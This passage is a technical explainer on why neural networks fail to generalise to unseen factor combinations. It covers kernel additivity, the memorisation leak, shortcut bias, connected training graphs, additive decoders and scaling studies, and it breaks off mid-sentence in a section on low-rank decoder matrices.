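Let φ(z) be the list of features that the model computes from a combination z. Its output is a weighted sum of them, f(z) = w · φ(z). Training starts with every weight at zero and changes the weights in small steps that reduce the squared error. Each step adds some multiple of the training examples' features to w, so the output always has the form

f(z) = Σ aᵢ K(z, zᵢ), with K(z, z′) = φ(z) · φ(z′).

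The sum runs over the training examples zᵢ, and training determines the numbers aᵢ. Each training example therefore affects the output in proportion to its similarity to z, as measured by the kernel K. If many sets of weights fit the training data, this procedure finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution.

Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many factor values they share, and they call such inputs compositionally structured. One-hot codes for x and y, placed side by side, meet this condition because the dot product of two inputs is 2 for identical positions, 1 for positions that share one coordinate and 0 otherwise. The assumption rules out resemblances between particular values, such as those of neighbouring positions, that a model could use instead of recombining factors.

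The fixed features come from a network with random weights. If its layers are infinitely wide, the similarity of two inputs after a layer depends only on their similarity before it. Pairs of inputs that share the same number of factor values therefore have the same similarity at every depth, so the result applies to deep networks as well as shallow ones.

With two factors, K takes only three values: k₀ for inputs that share nothing, k₁ for inputs that share one value and k₂ for identical inputs. It can be written as

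K = k₀ + (k₁ − k₀)·[same x] + (k₁ − k₀)·[same y] + (k₂ − 2k₁ + k₀)·[same x and y],

where a bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Now put this into the sum over training examples. The k₀ term gives every input the same constant. The [same x] term adds up the aᵢ of all training examples with the requested x, so the result depends on x alone, and the [same y] term does the same for y. The last term is zero in the held-out region, because no training example there matches in both. This leaves

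f(x, y) = c + f₁(x) + f₂(y).

The last term doesn't vanish for training pairs. It adds a separate number f₁₂(x, y) for each pair, which lets the model fit any training data, so the restriction doesn't show up in its training error.

Lippl and Stachenfeld prove the result for any number of factors and call it conjunction-wise additivity. The model's output for a test item is the sum of one number for each of the item's factor values and one for each conjunction of those values that occurred in training. If the test item is a small blue cube and training included small blue balls, the sum has a term for "small and blue" as well as terms for small, blue and cube.

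### A pixel that depends on both factors

Suppose x and y can each be 0 or 1, and a pixel is lit only when both are 1. The training data contain the other three cases, and the pixel is dark in all of them. For an additive function,

f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0 + 0 − 0 = 0,

but the correct value is 1.

A learner that has only ever seen this pixel dark arguably has no reason to light it. Suppose instead that the pixel's brightness is the product of an x part and a y part, each equal to 0.5 when its input is 0 and to 1 when its input is 1. The three training cases then have brightness 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. A learner that multiplies the parts can calculate the missing case correctly as 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 1, whereas the additive function gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. The training data do contain the answer here, but the model misses it because it adds the parts instead of multiplying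 them.

Lippl and Stachenfeld list the logical operation AND among the tasks that such models can generalise on, and multiplication among those they can't. AND needs only a yes-or-no answer, so the model can add the two truth values and output yes if the total exceeds 1.5. A threshold can't correct a wrong sum when the output has to be a particular number, such as a pixel's brightness.

### What this implies for the bump

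The darkness of each pixel in the bump task is also a product, g(i − x) · g(j − y). A kernel model with one-hot inputs therefore can't draw the bump correctly throughout a held-out square, however long it trains.

A purely additive model can be fitted to the training pictures from the 28 by 28 canvas with the 8 by 8 hole by choosing the functions c, f₁ and f₂ that minimise the squared error. For a position in the hole, the model then draws exactly the average of the 20 training pictures in the requested column, plus the average of the 20 in the requested row, minus the average of the 400 pictures whose row and column both miss the hole. With σ = 1, this is the same broken cross that the OR kernel predicts, but with arms twice as dark. The subtracted average only makes the four corners of the picture slightly too light.

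This closely resembles what Liang and colleagues found, which is that a failed drawing is roughly one picture for x plus one picture for y. They describe drawing the bump as a multiplicative task and overlaying stripes as an additive one. They also cite Lippl and Stachenfeld as part of an "emerging consensus" that generative networks respond to unfamiliar inputs by combining pieces of their training data. But they don't derive the extra bumps from the theorem, so the connection is an inference.

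The inference has gaps. The theorem assumes fixed features, but training changed every layer of the bump decoders. Bump and ramp codes also make neighbouring positions similar, which violates its assumption about the kernel. A convolutional decoder shares weights between pixels, so what it learns about one pixel can affect others. The OR kernel can't fill these gaps, because a model with that kernel couldn't distinguish two training positions in the same column.

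A more direct test would be to fit c + f₁(x) + f₂(y) to every pixel of the held-out drawings and report how much of their variation it explains. Lippl and Stachenfeld did this for their own networks, but nobody seems to have done it for the bump decoders.

The obstacle also depends on the scale of the output. The logarithm of a pixel's darkness is

−(i − x)²/4σ² − (j − y)²/4σ²,

which is a sum of an x part and a y part. An additive model that predicted logarithms could therefore in principle get every unseen position right, and a final exponential would turn its predictions into pictures. What defeats addition is the combination of a multiplicative picture with an output measured directly in darkness.

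### How strongly the features encode conjunctions

Even if the correct answers are additive, a kernel model may learn the wrong sum. This depends on how strongly its features encode single factor values compared with conjunctions, which Lippl and Stachenfeld measure with a quantity they call salience. For two factors, the salience of each single factor is

S = (k₁ − k₀) / (k₂ − k₀),

and the salience of the conjunction is the remainder, 1 − 2S. One-hot codes have S = 0.5, which leaves nothing for the conjunction. A linear readout from them can only add, and it can't even fit training data that aren't additive. At the other extreme, S = 0, the features treat each pair as a single item unrelated to any other.

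A random ReLU layer moves the features towards that extreme. If u is the similarity of two inputs before the layer, on a scale where identical inputs have similarity 1, the similarity after it is

u + (√(1 − u²) − u · arccos u) / π.

Two one-hot inputs that share one value start with a similarity of 0.5, and two that share nothing start at 0. After one layer these similarities are 0.61 and 0.32, which gives S = 0.43 and a conjunction salience of about 0.15. Further layers make all inputs more similar, but the extra similarity from sharing a value shrinks faster than the remaining difference between distinct inputs.

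Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the salience of the full conjunction approaches 1 as the number of random ReLU layers grows. In that limit, sharing a factor value no longer makes two inputs more similar to the model, which becomes a look-up table that returns memorised answers for training inputs and the same constant for everything else. But convergence is slow, and by the formula above, S is still about 0.20 after ten layers.

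With three factors, the salience of pairs rises over the first layers and later falls, while the salience of the full triple keeps rising. The depth at which the salience of pairs starts to fall depends on the activation function, so two networks with identical inputs can differ considerably in what they encode best.

### The memorisation leak

Lippl and Stachenfeld show the effect of salience with an addition task. Each of two items stands for a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model has to output the sum of the two values, so the target is additive by definition. The training set contains every pair in which at least one item has one of p chosen values. If the only chosen value is 0, for example, the model sees every item paired with items of value 0 and must then add pairs in which neither item has value 0.

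Take an item with value v that is outside the chosen set. To answer correctly on its training pairs, the model can store v in the number for the item, f₁(v), or in the numbers for the individual pairs, or partly in each. Only f₁(v) carries over to new pairs. Minimising the sum of squared weights makes a contribution cheaper the more salient the features behind it are, so the model chooses the f₁ that minimises

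f₁²/S + p(v − f₁)²/(1 − 2S).

The factor p appears because the item occurs in p training pairs, each of which needs its own memorised remainder. If the chosen values average zero, the contributions of the partner items cancel. Setting the derivative to zero gives f₁ = m·v, with

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

The model therefore outputs m(v₁ + v₂) for every unseen pair, even though it fits every training pair exactly. With S = 0.4, m is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, for p = 1, and 1.6/1.8, or about 0.89, for p = 4. For 2 + 1, the first model outputs 2 and the second about 2.67. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorisation leak. Part of the answer is stored in the numbers for individual training pairs, which don't contribute to the output for an unseen pair.

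The leak shrinks when each item has more partners, because every memorised remainder adds to what the model has to store, while it stores f₁(v) only once. It makes no difference whether the chosen values lie in the middle of the range or at its ends, so the kernel model interpolates no better than it extrapolates.

The table applies the formulas to random ReLU networks of different depths:

| Layers | S | Salience of the conjunction | m for p = 1 | m for p = 4 | m for p = 20 |
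|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

The last column applies to the bump task. A square hole leaves exactly this kind of training set, because it removes only the positions whose x and y are both in the hole's range. An 8 by 8 hole in a 28 by 28 grid leaves 20 values of each coordinate outside that range. In a shallow network, the leak would fade the drawings by only a few per cent. The leak can't explain why a decoder draws several bumps in the wrong places, but the additive form of the output can.

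### Shortcut bias

A second kind of error arises when a simple rule explains most of the training data. Lippl and Stachenfeld's example has three factors: a context with two values and two features with six values each. Half of each feature's values indicate category 1, and the other half indicate category 2. The correct answer is the first feature's category in context 1 and the second feature's category in context 2.

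A model can solve the task by adding two numbers, one determined by the context and the first feature, the other by the context and the second feature. The first number equals the first feature's category in context 1 and is zero in context 2. The second number is zero in context 1 and equals the second feature's category in context 2. Every pairing of a context with a single feature occurs in training, so a model that learned these numbers would also handle new pairings of the two features.

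In the hardest test, the training set lacks every combination in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. That removes 18 of the 72 combinations. Of the remaining 54, the rule "context 1 means category 1, context 2 means category 2" gets 36 right, or two thirds. A model can learn this rule and memorise the other 18 as conjunctions of all three factors. The rule is wrong on every held-out combination.

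The next test leaves out fewer pairings, so the training set has 64 combinations. The rule still gets 36 of them (9/16) right, barely better than guessing.

In each test, the kernel models scored either 100 per cent or 0 on the unseen combinations. In the hardest test, they succeeded only if their features encoded pairs of values strongly relative to single values. This relative strength depended on the number of layers and the activation function. A much wider range of models succeeded in the easier tests. The models that failed had large weights on the context alone and on the full conjunctions, as expected if they had used the shortcut.

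A milder form of this bias occurs even when a model only has to name one factor. Suppose a model learns to name the shape from small hearts, large hearts and large squares, and is then tested on a small square. Guessing the shape from size alone would be right for two of the three training cases. If correct answers score 1 on the training data and inputs with nothing in common have similarity zero, Lippl and Stachenfeld's formula gives the small square a score of 2S²/(1 − 2S²). With S = 0.4, this is about 0.47. The model still answers "square", but with less than half the margin it has on the training data, so a little noise in the code could change its answer. A perfectly separate code has S = 0.5 and keeps the full margin of 1.

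Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to depth, activation function and training set could explain why studies disagree about the benefits of disentanglement. It could reasonably explain part of the disagreement, since those studies differ in all three. But it concerns what happens after the encoder, and Montero and colleagues found errors in the encoder itself.

### Tests on trained vision networks

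To test whether the theory applies beyond kernel models, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained all the layers of ordinary vision networks on image versions of the addition and context tasks. Convolutional networks received handwritten digits, while ResNets and vision transformers received small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each category of image stood for one factor value, and the researchers assigned categories to values at random in each of ten repetitions. The networks trained on 20,000 to 40,000 samples.

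On the addition task, the convolutional networks' average answers for unseen pairs lay close to a straight line when plotted against the correct sums. The line was too shallow, as expected from the memorisation leak. ResNets and vision transformers showed the same pattern with more scatter. Larger training sets made the line steeper. Interpolation was generally no easier than extrapolation, although with p = 4 the line was shallower for the extrapolation set.

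Changing the distance between the digits also changed the salience in convolutional networks. The first layers of these networks combine nearby pixels, so overlapping digits should produce more conjunctive features than digits far apart. Measurements in an intermediate layer confirmed this, and greater distance also gave steeper lines. The effect was much weaker in vision transformers. Adding fully connected layers to the convolutional network made generalisation worse, which fits the result on deep random networks.

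On the context task, all three kinds of network scored above chance in the two easier tests and below chance in the hardest. The below-chance scores are good evidence for a shortcut, because a network that had learned nothing useful about the held-out combinations would score about 50 per cent, and only a systematically wrong rule would lead to a lower score.

An additive function also described the networks' answers to unseen combinations very well. It is less clear how much this shows, because the tasks themselves were additive, so a network that solved one by any method would give additive answers. It is more informative that the function fitted the unseen combinations better than it fitted training and unseen combinations together, as we would expect if the networks also memorised individual training pairs.

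ResNets and vision transformers did not fit the training data perfectly, so some of their compressed answers may have another cause. The agreement with the theory is only qualitative. In the convolutional networks, S changed substantially during training, so their features did not stay fixed. A higher S at the start generally went with a steeper line, but the increase in steepness did not match the formula for m, and the theory does not bound the difference.

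The results are even weaker for disentangled codes learned from images. Lippl and Stachenfeld fitted readouts to the codes of 1,800 models trained on dSprites with six disentanglement methods. The readouts' answers were mostly additive when averaged over many random tasks. But the similarities between codes were far from compositionally structured, and S did not predict the error on the addition task.

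### What changes when the features can learn

Researchers distinguish between lazy and rich regimes of training. In the lazy regime, the weights barely move from their starting values, so the kernel stays the same and the theory applies. In the rich regime, the features change to suit the task. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) lists the size of the initial weights, the scale of the readout and the learning rate among the factors that determine the regime.

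To get beyond addition, a network has to learn features that group factor values in a new way, not just weight some factors more than others. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) analyses a simple form of feature learning, in which a kernel model learns how strongly to weight each input coordinate. If the model only gave all the x units more weight than the y units, its answers to unseen pairs would still be additive, because Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem also holds when some factors count for more than others.

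Lippl and Stachenfeld found such a case in a task about equivalence. The model learns which pairs of items belong to the same group, for instance that A matches B and B matches C, and must infer that A matches C. No additive function can solve this task. If A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, the scores for (A, B) and (D, E) should be high and those for (A, E) and (D, B) low. But an additive function gives both pairs of scores the same total.

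Networks in the lazy regime fitted the training pairs and failed on the new ones, as the theorem predicts. Networks with initial weights a million times smaller, which put them in the rich regime, generalised correctly. Lippl and Stachenfeld trace this to a tendency to use few distinct features. A single hidden unit learned to respond in the same way to all items of a group, so a unit that worked for (A, B) and (B, C) also worked for (A, C). Convolutional networks trained on digit images also learned the task, but only when the two digits were far enough apart. They did not generalise at all when the digits overlapped.

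Feature learning also reduced the memorisation leak in some cases. When the training pairs for the addition task all contained a 4 or a −4, rich networks added the unseen pairs perfectly, whereas a kernel model with p = 2 would shrink every answer by a factor of 2S. But when the training pairs all contained a 0, the rich networks' answers were compressed too. Unlike kernel models, the rich networks did better at interpolation than at extrapolation.

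So networks that learn their features can go beyond addition, but they may not. Liang and colleagues trained all layers of their decoders with a standard optimiser and still got sums. They did not measure how much the kernel changed during training, so their decoders may have been closer to the lazy regime than one would assume. Repeating the bump task with much smaller initial weights would be an easy way to test this. If the extra bumps disappeared, the additive theory would explain them. If they remained, the explanation would also have to cover how convolutional decoders learn features.

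Later work has mostly extended the kernel theory. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, study a ranking task with an exception. The model learns which of two neighbouring items in a list of nine is higher, and also that item 6 ranks above item 4, which contradicts the order. Kernel models give each item a rank and compare two items by subtracting one rank from the other, which is again an additive function. They store the exception as a conjunction, but it still distorts the ranks, lowering the items before it and raising those after it. If the features are conjunctive enough, or if training penalises large weights strongly enough, the model wrongly places item 3 below item 7.

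Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned language models with one to four billion parameters on such rankings, such as those between invented sports teams. The models generalised to new pairs when the ranking had no exception, but when it had one, some made systematic errors on pairs with items on opposite sides of it. When they trained only the final readout and increased the penalty on changing its weights, the answers for items 3 and 7 eventually became consistently wrong, as the theory implies. This shows that additive behaviour isn't confined to small networks trained from scratch. But training only the readout keeps the features fixed, and a kernel theory should work best in that setting. Cheng and Lippl leave networks that learn their features to future work.

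Some failures stem more from gaps in the data than from the learning mechanism. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) reports simulations in which the training facts left a rule ambiguous. Networks of depth 1, 2 and 3 got 10.9, 3.2 and 2.6 per cent of the withheld compositions right. Adding one fact that resolved the ambiguity and continuing training raised accuracy to 77.4, 100 and 100 per cent. The networks of depth 2 and 3 also recovered faster, in a median of 160 and 60 epochs, compared with 1,850 for depth 1. Depth makes random features more conjunctive, but in these trained networks it helped once the data determined the answer.

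## Which training combinations are enough

In the simulations with an ambiguous rule, one extra fact was enough to determine the withheld answers. How many facts a learner needs depends on what it can assume about the target. If it can assume the target is a sum of one number per factor value, very few training combinations are enough, and a simple drawing shows which ones.

### Counting pairs for an additive target

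Suppose the correct output for (x, y) is a(x) + b(y), and the learner knows this form but not the values of a and b. The training set can be drawn as a graph with a dot for every value of x and a dot for every value of y, where a line joins two dots if that pair occurs in training. The training data determine the output for every pair (x, y) exactly when this graph is connected, meaning that you can get from any dot to any other by following lines.

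Take an unseen pair (x, y). If the graph is connected, some path leads from x to y through training pairs, for example from x to y′, then to x′, then to y. Adding the outputs along this path with alternating signs gives

f(x, y′) − f(x′, y′) + f(x′, y) = a(x) + b(y),

because a(x′) and b(y′) cancel. Longer paths work in the same way. If the graph falls into separate pieces, pick one piece, add 1 to all its a(x) and subtract 1 from all its b(y). No training output changes, but the outputs for pairs that link this piece to another do change, so the data can't determine them.

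If each value of two factors is a dot and each training pair is a line between two dots, connecting all 2n dots takes at least 2n − 1 lines. On a 28 by 28 grid, 55 of the 784 pairs (7 per cent) can therefore be enough, for example one full row plus one full column. For k additive factors with n values each, the minimum is k(n − 1) + 1, so ten factors with ten values each need only 91 of their ten billion combinations.

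The number of pairs isn't everything, though. Both of these grids contain 12 cells, and every value occurs in exactly two of them:

```
one connected ring      three separate pieces

■ ■ · · · ·             ■ ■ · · · ·
· ■ ■ · · ·             ■ ■ · · · ·
· · ■ ■ · ·             · · ■ ■ · ·
· · · ■ ■ ·             · · ■ ■ · ·
· · · · ■ ■             · · · · ■ ■
■ · · · · ■             · · · · ■ ■
```

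The learner can work out all 24 missing cells on the left, even without any one of the 12 training cells, but it can't work out any on the right.

Some connected sets are also more sensitive than others to errors in the training outputs, because these errors add up along the path to a missing cell. With a full row and column, three outputs are enough to calculate any missing cell. If their errors are independent, the typical error in the result is √3, or about 1.7, times that of a single output. A staircase of 55 cells along the diagonal of the 28 by 28 grid is connected too, but the path to the far corner uses all 55 outputs, so the typical error there is about 7.4 times that of a single output.

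A network may not learn the sum even when the training data determine it. Training on a full row and column is the p = 1 case of Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition task, where the memorisation leak is largest.

### The ring in the bump task

An 8 by 8 hole leaves the bump decoder 720 training positions, 13 times the minimum of 55. They form a connected graph, because every row and column that crosses the hole still has 20 training positions. If the pictures were additive, the training pictures would be more than enough to determine all the missing ones.

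The bump is a product, but the same count applies because its logarithm is a sum. A missing pixel value is then

f(x, y′) · f(x′, y) / f(x′, y′).

A decoder that multiplied could in principle fill the hole from 55 well-chosen positions, so having too few training combinations can't explain why Liang and colleagues' decoders failed. They failed because the function they learned was close to a sum.

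In practice, training on the ring would work poorly for a decoder that learned every pixel separately, even if it combined the two factors by multiplying. With σ = 1, the pixel at (14, 14) has a darkness of 0.018 in the training pictures for (10, 14) and (14, 10), and 0.0003 in the picture for (10, 10). The formula correctly gives 1 from these values, but if the 0.0003 were too high by only 0.001, it would give 0.25. A decoder that has learned that a vertical stripe looks the same in every row avoids this problem, because it can learn the stripe from rows where it is dark. So the right form includes what the pixels have in common as well as how the two factors combine.

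### When the rule of combination is known

The sprite experiment of Wiedemer and colleagues illustrates a theorem that covers sums, products and many other rules. They write the target as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)),

where each component function φ draws one part of the picture and C combines the parts. The learner knows C and has to find the φs. If its model uses the same C and fits the training data perfectly, the theorem guarantees correct outputs for all combinations under two main conditions. One is compositional support, which requires every value of each factor to occur in training. The other, sufficient support, requires each value to occur with enough different partners for every part of its component to show up in the output at least once.

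The proof uses rates of change. As z₁ changes, the picture changes at the rate φ₁ changes, multiplied by how strongly C responds to φ₁. If C responds to every pixel of the component, one can solve for the change in φ₁ and add up these changes from a known starting point. When C is a sum, it always responds fully, so one partner per value is enough.

Occlusion makes this harder. When one sprite covers another, the hidden pixels don't affect the picture, so the training data must also show the same background sprite with the front sprite somewhere else. The group therefore used two fixed states for the front sprite in the training pictures where the background sprite varied. The bump task barely meets the condition, because the part of a vertical stripe in the middle of the hole never appears at more than 2 per cent of its strength.

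Wiedemer and colleagues also trained their compositional network on pairs of sprites in similar states, which form a band along the diagonal of the grid. With a broad enough band, R² over all combinations was 0.945. When they narrowed the band so that the front sprite always covered some of the background sprite, R² dropped to 0.589 and varied a lot between runs. Leaving out a range of horizontal positions for one sprite lowered R² to 0.895, and the errors were concentrated at those positions.

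The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In one version, each component also had an adjustable transparency. No training set can satisfy the sufficient support condition in this case, because a fully transparent pixel never affects the picture. This version still had the highest R² of all, 0.979.

The most demanding assumption is that the learner knows C. This is reasonable for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but Wiedemer and colleagues say that for language, a model would have to learn C from data. The theorem also requires a perfect fit to the training data and gives no bound on the error if the fit is close but not perfect. Finally, it assumes that the learner receives the factor values with each picture.

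### When nobody labels the factors

An autoencoder receives only pictures and has to discover the factors itself. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, show that an additive decoder can be enough for this. Such a decoder divides the code into blocks, draws a picture from each block and adds up the pictures:

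f(z) = Σ f_B(z_B), with one term for each block B.

If the true process and the decoder are both additive, and the autoencoder reproduces its training pictures perfectly, then under some further assumptions each learned block corresponds to one true block. The decoder then produces the right picture for every new combination of block values. Lachapelle and colleagues call this Cartesian-product extrapolation.

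A further assumption is that the true pictures depend on the factors in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If the dependence were linear, the encoder could mix the factors and the decoder could unmix them without changing the pictures. The factors must also vary continuously, which excludes a list of separate colours. Finally, different values within a block must give different pictures.

The training region must also be path-connected, meaning that a continuous path within the region joins any two training combinations. Otherwise, a learned block could represent one object in one part of the region and a different object elsewhere. Path-connectedness is a stricter condition than having a connected graph. For example, two separate patches that cover the same range of y values have a connected graph, so an additive learner that knows the factor values could predict the unseen combinations, but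 the theorem for autoencoders doesn't apply.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with pictures of two balls at different heights, where the training set never showed both balls in the upper half. The additive decoder and an ordinary one both reproduced the training pictures with very small errors, but only the additive decoder could draw both balls high up. On these unseen combinations, the additive model scored 89.5 out of 100 for how well its learned codes matched the true heights, and the ordinary model scored 73.7, averaged over ten runs. The additive model scored lower when the training region wasn't path-connected.

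They conclude that disentanglement alone can't guarantee correct pictures outside the training region and that one also has to restrict the decoder. Two years later, the bump experiment gave a concrete example.

The additive assumption fails when one ball passes in front of the other, because what the rear ball adds to the picture then depends on where the front one is. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore removed all pictures with occlusion from a second experiment, in which the balls moved in both directions. Most decoders for scenes with several objects aren't strictly additive either, because they use masks to decide which object each pixel belongs to.

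The result also doesn't cover factors within a block. If a ball moves horizontally and vertically, both of its coordinates belong to the same block and may remain mixed. The same is true of a single object's shape and position, the pairing on which the autoencoders of Montero and colleagues failed. The theorem covers new pairings of objects, which is the easier half of the problem.

The encoder can fail on unseen combinations even if the decoder handles every recombined code correctly, because the encoder is never trained on pictures of those combinations. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023), a later paper by Wiedemer and others, therefore adds a consistency loss to the ordinary reconstruction loss. Each object has its own part of the code, called a slot. The autoencoder combines slots from different training pictures, decodes them into a new picture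 and encodes that picture again. The consistency loss penalises any difference between the resulting code and the combined slots. If both losses are zero, the paper's theorem guarantees that the encoder and decoder generalise to all combinations of objects.

This requires another set of assumptions. The decoder must be additive, and a small change to any pixel may come from only one object at a time. The training region must include every state of every object and be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two training combinations stays inside it. A band along the diagonal can satisfy both conditions on the region, but a ring around a hole and a grid with a missing corner are not convex.

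### Factors that interact

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) object in *Learning by Analogy* that additive models are too restrictive for real pictures, even when later extensions add polynomial terms. Their example is a model trained on pictures of peacocks and pictures of rice, but none of a peacock eating rice. In that picture the beak has to touch the grains, so it can't be made by simply adding a peacock to some rice. But if the model was also trained on pictures of a chicken eating rice, it may already have learned how a beak picks up rice.

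One theorem assumes that a picture results from several levels of variables. "Peacock" determines lower-level variables such as the beak and the tail, these determine still lower ones, and the last level consists of pixels. Each variable depends on a few others, its parents, and this dependence can be arbitrarily complex. The training combinations are enough for a new one if, for each variable, at least one of them covers all the values that the variable's parents can take in the new combination. Different training combinations can cover different variables, so pictures of chickens can cover the pecking and pictures of peacocks the tail. The fewer parents a variable has, the easier the condition is to meet.

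This weakens the additive assumption, because interactions no longer have to follow a particular formula. Kong and colleagues instead assume that the interactions occur in the training data at some lower level. The bump task doesn't meet this assumption. The pixel at (14, 14) depends on both coordinates, and no training picture has both close to 14, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. To get that pixel right, a decoder would have to know that the same rule applies at every pixel. The model also has to recover the hidden levels from pictures and captions, which requires further assumptions, for example that the picture contains enough information to work out all the hidden variables.

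### More images or more combinations

These theorems describe what a learner with the right assumptions could do. In a 2025 study of data scaling, Uselis and colleagues measured how many combinations standard vision networks need. They used two factors with n values each and put every value in k training combinations, which gives nk training pairs and n(n − k) unseen ones. For k = 2, the pairs form the connected ring shown above. Other properties, such as position or background, varied freely and had no labels.

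The group trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to predict both factors. They made the conditions as favourable as possible, for instance by choosing the training checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the unseen pairs. The datasets included 3DShapes, coloured handwritten digits and a version of dSprites with only hearts, which have no rotational symmetry.

With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was close to 100 per cent on the training pairs, but the group reports drops of 27 to 95 per cent on the unseen ones. For digits, the drop was about 78 per cent. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one factor, with drops ranging from 3 per cent for the orientation of a shape to 17 per cent for the colour of an object. The six training pairs already formed a connected graph, which needs only five pairs. As in the bump task, the failure came from how the network used the combinations.

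Uselis and colleagues then quadrupled the number of training images without adding new combinations, but accuracy on unseen pairs was still 60 to 80 per cent lower than on familiar ones. The main test used k = 1, which makes this result less informative. If red always goes with the digit 1 and green with the digit 2, a network can name the digit from the colour alone, and no number of such images will correct that. But more images also didn't help in a test on MPI3D with k = 2, where neither label determines the other.

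Adding combinations helped, whether the group raised k or n. When they raised n, they usually set k to n − 1, so the share of combinations in training also rose, from two thirds at n = 3 to nine tenths at n = 10. Results were also better at larger n when k stayed the same, even though the training set then covered a smaller share of the grid. This may be because having many values makes it harder to fit the training data with rules about particular pairs.

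The networks also came to represent the factors differently as the share of combinations increased. Uselis and colleagues checked whether the features of an image were close to a sum of one vector for each factor value, which they call a linearly factored representation. They also trained linear readouts on all combinations to see whether the features contained the factors at all:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy of readouts trained on all combinations | Accuracy of the network on unseen pairs | Sum of two vectors |
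|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Poor fit |
| 25 to 75% | About 100% | 60 to 80% | Fit improves |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

In the middle row, the features contain all the information to identify both factors, but a readout trained only on the familiar pairs still makes many mistakes. The sum structure and the accuracy on unseen pairs increase together, but this correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

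The group proves that if the features are exactly such sums, and the vectors for the two factors are sufficiently independent, a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value gets all the others right. This is the connected-graph argument applied to features instead of outputs. The ring has 2n pairs, one more than necessary. The proof treats these as 2n independent equations, but only 2n − 1 are independent, because adding them around the ring with alternating signs always gives zero. The result still holds because the sums still come out right. The choice of combinations matters, because the argument fails for the grid with three separate pieces, where every value also occurs twice.

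Two combinations per value are enough once a network has the right features, but networks trained from scratch developed such features only after training on most of the combinations. We therefore can't use the proposition to estimate how much data a network needs to learn them, though it would be useful for a pretrained encoder that already had them.

### Whether scaling is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained ordinary multilayer perceptrons on families of tasks built from M modules. Each module is a matrix of weights Θ. A task picks up to K modules, adds them up with weights z, and uses the result as the first layer of a small network:

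output = Ω · ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx),

where Ω is a second layer that all tasks share. The perceptron receives the input x and a description of the task and has to produce the same output. Redhardt and colleagues held out a share of the tasks, up to 99.9 per cent in some runs, and tested on those.

Generalisation improved as the number of training tasks grew. The number needed for an R² of 0.95 on the held-out tasks grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough training tasks, larger networks also did better, even though they could memorise more of those tasks. How the task was described made little difference. R² was 1.00 when the network received a list of modules or a sentence naming them, and 0.97 when it received only examples of the task's inputs and outputs.

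Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network can approximate the whole family to any fixed precision with a number of units that grows only in proportion to M, whereas memorising the tasks one by one would take exponentially many. The general solution therefore becomes far simpler than memorisation as the family grows. This fits the results, but the theorem doesn't prove that training finds the general solution.

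The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they added different kinds of data. Uselis and colleagues added more images of the same combinations and found little benefit. Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations, which helped, as it also did in the vision experiments. In July 2025, their paper was titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The October version says "can lead" and makes the result conditional on the training tasks covering the task family well enough. Every module has to appear, and for this kind of task no group of modules may appear only with each other, which rules out layouts like the three separate pieces.

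The shares of held-out combinations aren't comparable either. With 25 modules and six per task, there are 177,100 possible selections, so training on 1 per cent of them means 1,771 selections, with each module occurring in about 425. In the vision experiments with k = 2, each value occurs in only two training combinations, even when the training combinations make up two thirds of the grid. The number of partners per value seems to matter more than the share of the grid, as it does for the memorisation leak.

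The perceptrons receive a description that identifies the modules, while a vision network has to learn to separate colour from shape in the pixels, where the two can be hard to tell apart. Redhardt and colleagues also drew their training tasks at random in their main experiments, whereas the bump decoders' training data left out a single block of positions. The decoders had trained on about 92 per cent of all positions and still failed in that block, so training on many combinations does not guarantee generalisation when the missing ones all lie together.

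## Decoders and training data that keep factors separate up to the output

Some decoders have succeeded in a held-out block of positions without training on any combination inside it. Researchers achieved this by changing the decoder's structure, the penalties on its weights or the kinds of picture in the training set. Most of these changes also give the network information about the factors or the layout of an image that an ordinary decoder has to learn from examples. Whether a change would work on other data depends largely on whether that information is available there.

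### One matrix for every coordinate value

Liang and colleagues first changed how the coordinates enter the network. With a one-hot code, their modified network stores one matrix for each value of x and one for each value of y. A 28 by 28 image therefore needs 56 matrices, each the size of the image (784 numbers). To draw a bump at (14, 14), the network passes the matrices for x = 14 and y = 14 to later layers, such as a small convolutional network, which produce the image.

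This structure wasn't enough by itself. After ordinary training, the signal in the matrices broke down where they crossed the held-out region. Liang and colleagues therefore write each matrix as a sum of at most r simple patterns,

W(i, j) = Σₙ λₙ vₙ(i) uₙ(j),

where vₙ describes how pattern n varies from row to row, uₙ describes how it varies from column to column, and λₙ is its strength. The smallest number of patterns that add up to a matrix is its rank. A vertical stripe has rank 1, because it is a single peak across the columns, repeated unchanged in every row.

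Training then minimises the squared error plus two penalties. With pₙ = λₙ² / Σ λₘ² as the share of pattern n in the total strength, they are

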